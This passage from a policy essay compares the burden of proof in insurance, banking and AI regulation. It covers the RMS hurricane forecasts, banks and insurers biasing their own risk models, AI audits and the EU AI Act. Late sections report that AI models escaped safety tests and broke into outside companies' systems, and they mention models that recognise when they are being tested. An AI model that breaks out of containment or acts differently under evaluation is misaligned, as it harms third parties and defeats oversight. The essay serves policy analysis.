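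The forecast implied at least 11 US landfalls from 2006 to 2010. There were four, and none of them was in Florida.

In the actuarial newsletter Risk Management (2009), Karen Clark compared the forecasts with events after three years. She had founded AIR Worldwide, a competitor of RMS.

| 2006 to 2008 | Long-term average | RMS forecast, as derived by Clark | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlantic hurricanes | 17.7 | 25.2 | 19 |
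| US landfalls | 5.1 | 7.2 | 4 |
| Insured US losses | $30 billion | $42 billion | $13.3 billion |

Clark derived the forecasts by applying RMS's 40 percent increase in losses to every row. That overstates the landfalls, because RMS expected some of the extra losses to come from stronger storms. RMS's own rate of 2.1 landfalls a year gives 6.3, which is closer to the actual number but still too high. By 2009 Clark ran her own consultancy, and her comparison also reflected badly on her old firm, which had forecast the same 40 percent increase in 2006. According to Artemis, a reinsurance news site, her report on the full five years found that all three major modelling firms had severely overestimated losses.

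RMS told PropertyCasualty360 (2011) that Clark had misunderstood the models' purpose, which was to estimate an average rate, not to predict the number of landfalls in a particular five years. This is partly right. If landfalls follow a Poisson distribution, a true rate of 2.1 a year would produce four or fewer in five years about 2 percent of the time, and a true rate of 1.7 would do so about 7 percent of the time, so the four that occurred were unlikely at either rate. But exactly four is about three times as likely at 1.7, the long-term average, so someone who began undecided between the two rates should have ended up about 75 percent confident in the lower one.

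The reply also makes the forecast very hard to refute. In an exchange published in *RMS Response to Forecast Evaluation* (Pielke, 2007), RMS's Robert Muir-Wood argued that two quiet years proved nothing and that the consistency of three successive projections was interesting. Roger Pielke, a policy researcher, asked whether RMS still stood by its forecast of losses 40 percent above average for 2006 to 2010. Unless the forecaster answers that kind of question in advance, a regulator can't say what result would count against the forecast.

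Pielke sat on RMS's 2008 panel. By then the firm had adopted a more formal method, in which seven experts each distributed 30 tiddlywinks among 39 forecasting models to weight them. The expected number of strong landfalls fell from 0.9 to 0.8 a year. When Pielke later assigned the weights at random, he got almost the same result. The experts' choices had hardly affected the forecast, which depended mostly on the list of models RMS gave them. RMS had stopped using the panel by late 2010.

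Florida's run without a hurricane landfall ended with Hermine in 2016. Irma, Michael, Ian, Helene and Milton then hit the state between 2017 and 2024, and six hurricanes made landfall in the US in 2020. Over the 20 years to 2025, the country averaged roughly 1.6 landfalls a year, close to the old average. This suggests that the panel was wrong to expect a lasting increase in landfalls to begin at once. The climate's effect on hurricanes may still have changed, since busy and quiet periods can cancel out in the average and stronger storms do more damage even if landfalls don't increase.

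The dispute continued after the forecast period ended. InsuranceERM's *RMS responds to AIR's attack on hurricane risk modelling* (2018) reports that RMS said it was still the only modelling firm with a forward-looking five-year view, and that AIR was still criticising the use of sea temperatures to produce one. Florida now requires climate adjustments to be based on the scientific literature, which at least gives reviewers evidence they can check without having attended an expert meeting.

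### Long-term care: a promise priced decades ahead

RMS's customers found out within five years that its forecast had been too high. Long-term care insurers made the opposite mistake and took much longer to discover it. Their policies pay for help with tasks such as washing and dressing, at home or in a nursing home. People often buy one around age 60 and claim in their eighties. Actuaries who priced these policies in the 1980s or 1990s had little past data for estimating how many customers would drop their coverage, how many would need care and for how long, and what interest the premiums would earn. Insurers generally meant the premium to stay level for life.

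Actuaries often assumed that about 5 percent of customers would let their policies lapse each year, as they might with other insurance. The true figure was nearer 1 percent. Someone who drops a policy usually gets nothing back, and the premiums already paid help to cover everyone else's claims, so an insurer that expects too many lapses charges too little. Leaving out deaths, the share of policies that remain after 20 years is:

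At 5 percent: 0.95²⁰ = 36 percent

At 1 percent: 0.99²⁰ = 82 percent

The insurer therefore has 2.3 times as many people to care for as it planned. It has also collected more premiums, but not enough to cover the extra cost. Suppose each customer who still has a policy after 20 years then costs the insurer $100,000. The table gives the level yearly premium that would exactly cover this.

| Assumptions | Premium needed |
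| --- | --- |
| 5% lapse, 7% interest | $1,145 |
| 1% lapse, 7% interest | $2,004 |
| 1% lapse, 4% interest | $2,864 |
| 1% lapse, 4% interest, care costs 20% more | $3,436 |

None of the original assumptions looks absurd, but together the errors triple the price. In reality, interest rates did fall sharply, and many people needed care for longer than insurers had expected. An insurer that discovers the problem after ten years can't collect the missing premiums for those years, so it has to ask its customers, by then in their seventies, for an even larger increase.

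Pennsylvania's insurance regulator took control of one such company, Penn Treaty, in January 2009 and later that year asked a court to liquidate it. The court refused in 2012 but agreed in March 2017. About 76,000 policyholders then depended on state guaranty associations, which are funded by other insurers and pay claims only up to a cap.

General Electric had reinsured many old long-term care policies. In January 2018 it announced an after-tax charge of $6.2 billion and said it would put about $15 billion into its insurance subsidiaries over seven years. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that between 2015 and 2017 GE had lowered its projections of future claims costs while current costs were rising, without telling investors how uncertain the projections were. GE paid a $200 million penalty in 2020 to settle that and other disclosure charges, without admitting or denying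 them.

The early rules guarded mainly against premiums that were too high, but the problem was premiums that were too low. They commonly required an insurer to expect to spend at least 60 percent of premiums on claims, which sets no minimum price. In 2000, the NAIC changed its model regulation to require an actuary to certify that the premium will be enough under "moderately adverse" conditions, with no increases expected. An insurer that later needs an increase must generally spend 85 percent of the extra premium on claims, which makes it less profitable to start low and raise the price later.

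A 2014 revision added a minimum margin of 10 percent of lifetime claims and a yearly certification. In the example above, the margin would have raised the original premium from $1,145 to about $1,260, but the lapse error alone required $2,004. The yearly certification would have been far more valuable. An insurer with 10,000 policies should see 500 lapses a year if the lapse rate is 5 percent and 100 if it is 1 percent, so it can detect the mistake many years before the claims arrive.

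### Asking experts about AI

Researchers who elicit estimates of AI risk use more careful procedures than RMS did in 2005. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses one called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first answers alone and writes down the reasons. The group then discusses its disagreements, each expert estimates again, and the organisers combine the new estimates mathematically without asking for consensus. To reduce overconfidence, experts give their lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, then state how confident they are that the range contains the truth.

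*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) applied IDEA to one step of a cyberattack. Security experts looked at the hardest problem a hypothetical AI model could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. They estimated the chance that a criminal group using this model would successfully develop and deploy malware. Repeating the question with harder problems produced a curve that converts a test score into a probability.

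In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) questioned nine security experts in two rounds for one of SaferAI's models of hacking risk. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more on harder exercises, so their judgement was least settled for the most capable AI models, where a regulator would need it most. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

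The language models that stood in for experts gave probabilities similar to the human panel's but a lower total risk, and they were more certain of it, especially at high levels of AI capability. A developer that replaced its human panel with a simulated one could therefore get a lower and more confident estimate of its own risk. Developers will be tempted to do this because, as the workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out, few people understand both AI development and the danger in question, and their time is expensive.

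When experts disagree widely, the method of averaging can determine whether a system passes. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of a particular disaster at 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 5 percent, and the legal limit is 1 percent. The ordinary average is 1.5 percent, so the system fails. The geometric mean (the fourth root of the four numbers multiplied together) is 0.27 percent, so it passes. RMS's choice of average made no difference because its scientists nearly agreed. An AI regulator would have to set the method before anyone saw the experts' estimates.

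### A forecast that changed in three months

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared published forecasts of AI progress with 18 months of events. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem the month before, though formal validation could take several years. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were further off than AI experts in general. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent in September. Most of the errors were underestimates, so averaging the forecasts of more experts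 would not have removed them.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, publishes its revisions, so outsiders can follow how its judgement moves.

| Date | What changed |
| --- | --- |
| December 2025 | A new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous one |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
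| August 2026 | Forecasts became slightly earlier, and the team felt somewhat more confident |
| November 2026 | The whole team expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers in 2027; Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had previously given even odds of it before 2029 |

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes the last change mainly to one report by METR, which evaluates AI models. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about the difficulty of test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

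METR then guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, this would mean AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, the forecasters' most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November. But METR also said it would not be surprised by a total of 1.3, in which case the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.2. The public version of the report leaves out the specific evidence for an important finding, that growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration.

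*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how many other forecasters also reconsidered their dates after the report. If they now agree, it is partly because they all read the same document, much as the scientists in Bermuda had all studied the same storms.

### Whether an unstable judgement can prove anything

A regulator should care more about a forecaster's record than about how steady the forecast is. RMS's panels gave almost the same answer in 2005, 2006 and 2007, and the forecast still missed. A sharp change can be reasonable. The AI Futures Project changed its forecast because the evidence surprised it, published the low odds it had given, and tried to work out why its model had been wrong.

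Instability limits what a judgement can prove. Suppose a developer argues that its safeguards will be adequate for two years because dangerous capabilities are at least three years away. If well-informed people can move their estimates of such a date more than a year earlier within three months, the argument does not meet a burden of proof, even if the date turns out to be right. A regulator that had to prove the danger would also fail on this evidence, as with the trial of AI help in the laboratory.

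Scoring the experts would make their judgements more useful. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) credits Roger Cooke with formalising performance weighting in 1991. In Cooke's method, experts also answer test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. If an expert gives 90 percent ranges for 20 quantities, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true value. An expert with only 10 ranges that do is badly overconfident and should get little or no weight. An expert whose ranges are accurate but too wide to be useful should also get less weight. For AI, the test questions could be how a developer's next model will score on particular tests, or how many incidents of a certain kind the developer's monitors will find in the next quarter.

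Some forecasters already submit to this kind of check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters and a team of ten AI systems competed on the same questions, and that chance could easily explain the small difference in their scores. These forecasts could be scored because the answers came within months. Skill at such questions may not carry over to predicting a catastrophe that has never happened, so a good score should be only a minimum qualification for giving evidence about one.

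The same records could set the safety margin. If a developer's systems have failed up to three times as often as it estimated, a claim of no more than one failure in 100,000 tasks should require a best estimate of one in 300,000. A developer with no record would need a larger margin, because nobody would know how wrong its experts tend to be.

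## What happens when firms grade their own models

A safety margin based on past errors corrects for honest mistakes. It works less well if a firm's estimates become more optimistic when it has more to gain from them. One wrong estimate can't show whether this is happening, since honest estimates are often wrong too. Economists have therefore looked for cases where several firms estimated the same risk, or where one firm estimated similar risks under different rules.

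### Several banks, one loan

The strongest evidence comes from banks, which, like insurers, must hold capital against their risks. The international rules known as Basel II let a bank use its own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement.

*The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses German loan records from when these rules took effect. According to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, supervisors certified the models one loan portfolio at a time, starting in 2007. A bank could therefore have some loans under its own model and others still under the standard approach, which didn't use the bank's estimates. This let the researchers compare loans at the same bank in the same economy.

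In an earlier working paper, Behn and colleagues found that the banks underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. A bank that predicted 10 defaults per 1,000 loans, for example, would have had 15 to 20. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans they assessed with their own models, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than they had estimated. In the 2022 version, they found that banks understated risk more when they had more to gain from it.

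The main doubt is about timing, because the financial crisis began soon after the rules took effect and defaults rose beyond many honest forecasts. Comparing loans within a bank helps, since both groups of loans went through the same recession. But portfolios were not certified in random order, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) avoids this problem by studying syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Each bank estimates the chance of default on the same loan, so differences between the estimates can't come from differences between borrowers. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. The pattern also held within individual banks over time, and it was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. The 2014 version, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*,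 puts the difference in default probability at up to one percentage point across a bank's portfolio.

Banks can also honestly reach different estimates for the same loan. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links these differences to credit models and private information as well as incentives. A Federal Reserve study of nine banks found that their default estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks' estimates were consistently higher or lower than the others'. Honest disagreement alone wouldn't explain why a bank's estimates fall when its capital does.

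### Bonds with one owner

Many corporate bonds seldom trade, and a life insurer that can't find an outside price for one may use its own valuation model. *Internal Models, Make Believe Prices, and Bond Market Cornering* (Sen and Sharma, 2020) examined the corporate bonds of 350 US insurance groups from 2004 to 2016. In 2008, insurers valued about 45 percent of these bonds, measured by face value, with their own models. These models received little official scrutiny, unlike the capital models that European supervisors approve.

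Insurers generally record a bond in their regulatory accounts at roughly what they paid for it. If its market value falls far enough below that because the borrower has become less creditworthy, the insurer has to write the bond down, which reduces its capital. An insurer that reports a high enough market value can avoid the write-down.

Sen and Sharma measured bond values by credit spread, the extra yearly yield a bond offers over government debt. A lower spread means a higher price. In the 2008 crisis, the spreads that insurers calculated with their own models rose much less than those based on outside prices.

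| What Sen and Sharma compared with the insurer's own valuation | How much lower the insurer's spread was in 2008 |
| --- | --- |
| Similar bonds with outside prices | 2.2 percentage points |
| Other bonds from the same borrower | 0.4 points |
| The same bond, valued by another insurer from outside prices | 1.2 points, for insurers with the least capital |

The first gap equals about $8 per $100 of face value. The gap was zero for the safest bonds but reached 8.5 percentage points for those rated B or below, which insurers were most likely to have to write down.

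The most telling comparison is between insurers that paid different prices for the same bond. Suppose one paid $70 and another paid $80, and the bond's true value then fell to $60. To avoid a write-down, the first would need to report a value of about $70 and the second about $80. In 2008 and 2009, among insurers that used their own models, those that had paid more for a bond reported higher values for it. Sen and Sharma found no such pattern in other years, or in 2008 among bonds with outside prices.

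In *Discussion of Sen and Sharma (2020)*, presented at an academic conference, Oh (2021) was "not yet convinced (but almost!)" that insurers had misreported on purpose. A badly built model might unintentionally overvalue bonds whenever markets freeze, but an ordinary modelling error wouldn't make a bond's current value depend on what its owner once paid. Either way, insurers overstated their capital. Sen and Sharma estimate that with accurate values, it would have fallen by a further $9 billion to $18 billion in 2008, for a total drop of 14 to 16 percent instead of the reported 11 percent.

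In states with more examiners per insurer, the gap was smaller for bonds that several local insurers owned, where examiners could compare valuations. More examiners made no measurable difference for bonds with a single local owner. After a 2008 rule change gave insurers more freedom to value their own bonds, the insurers that had relied most on their own models bought more bonds that were opaque or had few other owners.

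### How far the bank results carry over

Sen and Sharma's results suggest that insurers respond to the same incentive as banks. In both industries, the bias was greatest at firms short of capital. Supervisory approval doesn't seem to remove the bias, since German supervisors had certified the models that understated defaults.

The size of the bias found at banks is harder to apply to insurers. Most UK insurers hold about twice the capital they need, so they have less reason to underestimate their risk than a bank close to its minimum. Their capital models also have to pass use and validation tests, though banks faced similar tests. But a bias in an insurer's estimate of its one-in-200-year loss would be much harder to detect. A bank sees defaults every year and can compare its estimate with those of other banks in the same syndicate, while an insurer's total risk is not estimated by any other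 insurer. The drift towards lower capital that UK regulators found at some insurers is consistent with the bank results, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Moving the risk out of view

A firm can also keep its estimate and move the risk to a place with weaker rules. After US regulators made life insurers hold larger reserves for some policies in the early 2000s, several states began to let insurers set up lightly regulated subsidiaries called captives. *Shadow Insurance* (Koijen and Yogo, 2013) used insurers' annual filings to track policies that insurers moved to affiliated reinsurers, which had no credit rating and faced looser reporting and capital rules.

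Their example starts with an insurer that owns $10 in bonds and sells policies for $100. The strict rule requires a reserve of $110, which leaves the insurer with no capital. The insurer then pays its captive the $100 to take over the policies. The captive needs a reserve of only $90, covers the difference with a bank's letter of credit, and can pay the remaining $10 to the parent company as a dividend. The insurer has its $10 of capital back. The group now holds $100 of assets against policies that required $110 under the strict rule, although all of the risk is still within the group.

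Liabilities in these affiliates grew from $11 billion in 2002 to $364 billion in 2012. Insurers that used them moved 25 cents of every dollar insured into them in 2012, up from 2 cents in 2002. Reinsurance with unrelated companies stopped growing after 2006, which suggests that insurers used the affiliates to hold less capital and pay less tax rather than to spread risk. Koijen and Yogo estimate that counting the moved liabilities would lower the average capital ratio of these insurers by 53 percentage points and raise their estimated chance of default within ten years by a factor of 3.5.

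Those figures assume that the captives have no capital by the stricter accounting rules and that the moved policies are as risky as the ones that stayed. The first assumption is plausible, since six of the eight captives whose accounts Iowa published had significantly negative capital by those rules, but most captives' accounts are secret. Koijen and Yogo acknowledge that they can't tell whether moving policies to captives increases expected losses or simply offsets reserve requirements that were too high. They also estimate that the average insurer using captives would charge about 10 percent more for life insurance without them.

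Offshore reinsurance has continued to grow. Bloomberg's *US life insurers push more risk offshore* (2026) reports that offshore deals covered $1.06 trillion of US life insurers' general-account reserves in 2025, nearly 52 percent of the reserves they had reinsured. That total includes deals with unrelated companies, so it isn't comparable with the $364 billion.

### An "A" for fragile insurers

An outside assessor doesn't always solve the problem, as home insurance in Florida shows. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy many US mortgages, require a home's insurer to have a minimum financial rating. As large national insurers left risky areas, small local ones replaced them, and Demotech rated most of these. Demotech-rated insurers' share of the Florida market rose from almost nothing in the 1990s to more than half in 2018.

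Sastry, Sen and Tenekedjieva (2024), in *When Insurers Exit*, combined insurers' accounts with their ratings and county-level records of their policies. Over about a decade, 19 percent of Demotech-rated insurers became insolvent, while none of those with traditional ratings did. The paper tested whether Demotech was more lenient by working out how ratings from AM Best, an older agency, depended on an insurer's finances, then applying the same pattern to Demotech's clients. It found that most of those clients would not have qualified under that pattern.

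One example is Magnolia, which entered Florida in April 2008 with an "A" rating from Demotech and took over more than 100,000 policies from Citizens, the state-backed insurer, by the end of the year. Its predicted AM Best rating was B-minus, too low for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to accept. Magnolia had projected losses of 25 percent of premiums, but they came to 47 percent. It was in liquidation two years after entering Florida.

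The predicted ratings are only estimates, and AM Best might have judged small Florida insurers differently from the companies it usually rates. These insurers would probably have failed more often whoever rated them, but a rating is supposed to reflect that risk. Three senators wrote in a December 2025 letter, published by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2025), that 99.7 percent of Demotech's ratings were "A" or higher, so the ratings could hardly separate strong insurers from weak ones.

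Mortgage lenders behaved as if they knew this. When insurers in an area became more fragile, lenders rejected more applications for large mortgages, which they had to keep, but not for smaller ones that they could sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. An auditor's certificate is less convincing if the people who rely on it become more careful when their own money is at risk.

### The cost of strict price regulation

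Strict regulation can also distort numbers. *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance* (Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva, 2022) used insurers' rate filings and prices by ZIP code to study home insurance across US states. After losses, insurers in strictly regulated states raised their rates less often and by smaller amounts. They compensated by raising rates in states with looser rules, so some homeowners helped to pay for risks in other states. An earlier abstract by Oh and colleagues reports that prices reflected risk least in the most strictly regulated states.

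Strict states may also differ from lenient ones in weather, politics or competition. The published version of *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance* partly addresses this by comparing places on either side of state borders, where such differences should be smaller. Whether prices should match risk exactly is a separate question, and *Prospects and challenges of risk-based insurance pricing for disaster adaptation* warns that letting them match may leave fewer homes insured.

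The problem here is more that the regulator resists price increases even when the evidence supports them than that firms bear the burden of proof. If approval depends on what a regulator will tolerate, firms learn to file an acceptable price and recover the difference elsewhere. An AI regulator that refused well-supported applications could create a similar problem, since developers might release their systems in other countries or keep the most capable ones for internal use.

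### Choosing which AI scores to publish

AI developers test their own models and largely decide which results to publish. The best-documented example of selective reporting concerns popularity, not safety. It comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, a lead that should win a model about 64 percent of its contests. The researchers also submitted private versions to the real leaderboard and confirmed that picking the best result raised the score, even when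 the versions were identical or nearly so.

Part of a 100-point gain could be real, because a company that tries ten different versions may find a better one. If the versions are identical, any gain is luck. The same kind of selection would make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model fails 3 percent of the time, and its developer runs a test of 1,000 independent scenarios ten times. The lowest of the ten failure rates will average about 2.2 percent. If the developer publishes only that rate, it will be reporting a real measurement but understating the risk by more than a quarter.

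There is much less evidence on whether developers understate safety risks than there is for banks. A study like the one on German banks would need developers to predict failure rates and then record what happened. A study like the one on syndicated loans would need a developer and an outsider to score the same model on the same scenarios. When a developer tests its own model privately, an examiner has no second figure to compare the result with, as with a bond that has only one owner.

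### What an AI audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors supply the second figure. The auditors would verify leading AI companies' safety and security claims and judge the companies' practices against their own policies, the law and industry best practice. Most outside assessments now rely on public information. When a company grants deeper access, it can strongly influence what the assessors examine and whether they publish the results.

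The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels, ranked by how much confidence an audit can support. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At Level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At Level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

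Auditors might need to see a model's internals, records of its training and of how the company used its computing power, and minutes of safety decisions. They would also interview staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could inspect the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement, much as Florida's reviewers inspect hurricane models. The auditors would choose their own measures instead of just checking the company's. They would also have to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested, and deeper access may make this recognition easier to detect.

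The audit would cover systems that a company uses only internally, because developers could get around a rule limited to released products, much as life insurers used captives to get around theirs. Each finding would come with its assumptions and expire when they stopped being true, for example after a model update.

The proposal's weakness is that the companies most in need of scrutiny have the least reason to volunteer for it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, which would give developers a commercial reason to agree to be audited. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from the extra demand. That is a reason to want evidence that audits find problems, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

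### Who pays the auditor

An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also calls for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A separate body, with standards approved by the government, would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

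Florida's experience shows that payment is only part of the problem. Insurers also pay AM Best and S&P for ratings, yet those agencies gave a much wider range of grades. They rate companies across the country, whereas much of Demotech's business was with small insurers that often couldn't get a rating elsewhere. An AI auditor would be in an even weaker position if it depended on two or three developers for most of its income.

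Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues published more direct evidence in 2013, from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment rule alone.

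An AI regulator could copy the arrangement by charging developers a levy and assigning auditors itself. Repeating some of the measurements would be harder, because few people have the skills and an outsider would need the same access as the first auditor.

Government control could also expose auditors to political pressure. In 2022, Demotech warned that it might downgrade up to 27 Florida insurers, which could have left many homeowners without the insurance their mortgages required. According to the senators' letter, the state's chief financial officer called Demotech a "rogue ratings agency", and Demotech later downgraded one insurer and withdrew the ratings of two others. The senators suspect that political pressure changed the outcome, though Demotech may also have received better information from the insurers. A government that relies on a few AI developers for defence or economic growth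 might put similar pressure on their auditors, and paying the auditors from a public fund could make that pressure harder to resist.

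## What AI developers must now show, and to whom

The laws now in force leave most of the testing and judging to AI developers themselves. They differ in whether a developer must publish its evidence or use it to prove a claim. A developer with a duty to publish must release an accurate account of its risks, and it complies even if the account reveals a serious danger. A duty to prove bars a developer with weak evidence from proceeding. California's insurance law imposes a duty to prove. US state laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) mainly impose duties to publish, and the European Union's rules fall in between.

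### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has "systemic risk". Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details how developers can meet the AI Act's safety requirements. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance, though following it is not conclusive evidence. The Act requires developers that don't sign to show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

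A developer that follows the Code works through these steps before a release:

1. It sets out in advance what risk it will accept, usually as tiers of measurable capability, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.
2. It identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
3. It estimates the probability and severity of each risk, adds a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
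4. It goes ahead only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards or restricts the model, then repeats the assessment.
5. It sends the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a Model Report that justifies the decision in detail and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop holding.

This is much like a rate filing, except that the developer sets the standard as well as providing the evidence that it has been met. The Code sets no maximum risk and accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate". It also gives no formula or minimum for the safety margin, though the margin must account for the accuracy of similar past assessments, tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and attackers who get around the safeguards.

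The requirements for evidence are stricter. Developers must report all test results relevant to understanding the risks, and explain how they ran and scored the tests. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a model fails in 3 percent of scenarios, five random samples have only about a 14 percent chance of including a failure, so the AI Office would often need to use its right to ask for more.

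Developers must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. The first applies if they search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still find nobody suitable. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second applies if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. A developer may disregard minor increases in capability in this comparison, and the Code doesn't limit how many times in a row it can do so. UK insurance supervisors add up small model changes to prevent this kind of drift.

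The developer must send the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith and has sent an interim version. In insurance terms, this is "file and use" with an option close to "use and file". For its most capable models, the developer must update the report at least every six months unless, for example, the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. The Code assigns responsibility for risk to boards and executives, but nobody has to certify the report under oath the way insurance executives and actuaries must in Florida.

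### The Commission's powers

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €10 billion in annual global turnover could be fined up to €300 million.

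The developer has to justify a release, but a weak Model Report doesn't keep a model off the market unless the Commission acts to stop it. The result therefore depends on how quickly officials can read the report, test its claims and make a decision. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argued that regulation should start with broad principles and move towards specific rules later. It assumed that developers were best placed to improve safety practices, and that regulators were better at judging those practices than at writing detailed rules. But it also assumed that developers' incentives did not match the public interest, so it recommended close oversight and an urgent increase in regulators' capacity.

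The EU has adopted the broad principles faster than it has built that capacity. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, wants the AI Office to have more resources, technical expertise and political backing (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

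### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The first major test of these powers concerns models that escaped from safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models the same summer. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had got into three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

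OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

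The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act doesn't apply. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, described the act to Soares as product legislation, built around ideas such as "placing on the market". On this reading, a developer doesn't have to justify a test of an unreleased model to the AI Office, even if the test harms outsiders.

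The Commission reads the act more broadly. It told Soares that a developer's duties for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Bloomberg's sources suggested that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the models did reach real companies. But the act's definition of such testing seems to assume that the developer meant to test outside the laboratory. The exclusion could also apply to some models and not others, because it ends once a model is on the market, even if the developer keeps testing that model.

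Under the narrow reading, developers could do their riskiest work in settings where they don't have to prove anything. A broad reading would hinder safety researchers, who need to run dangerous tests to find out what models can do. Regulators could reasonably require developers to justify how they contain a test without requiring proof that the model itself is safe.

Even a clear duty to report doesn't guarantee that the regulator hears about an incident. Soares writes that, according to the Commission, OpenAI did not file a required report on a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

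### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

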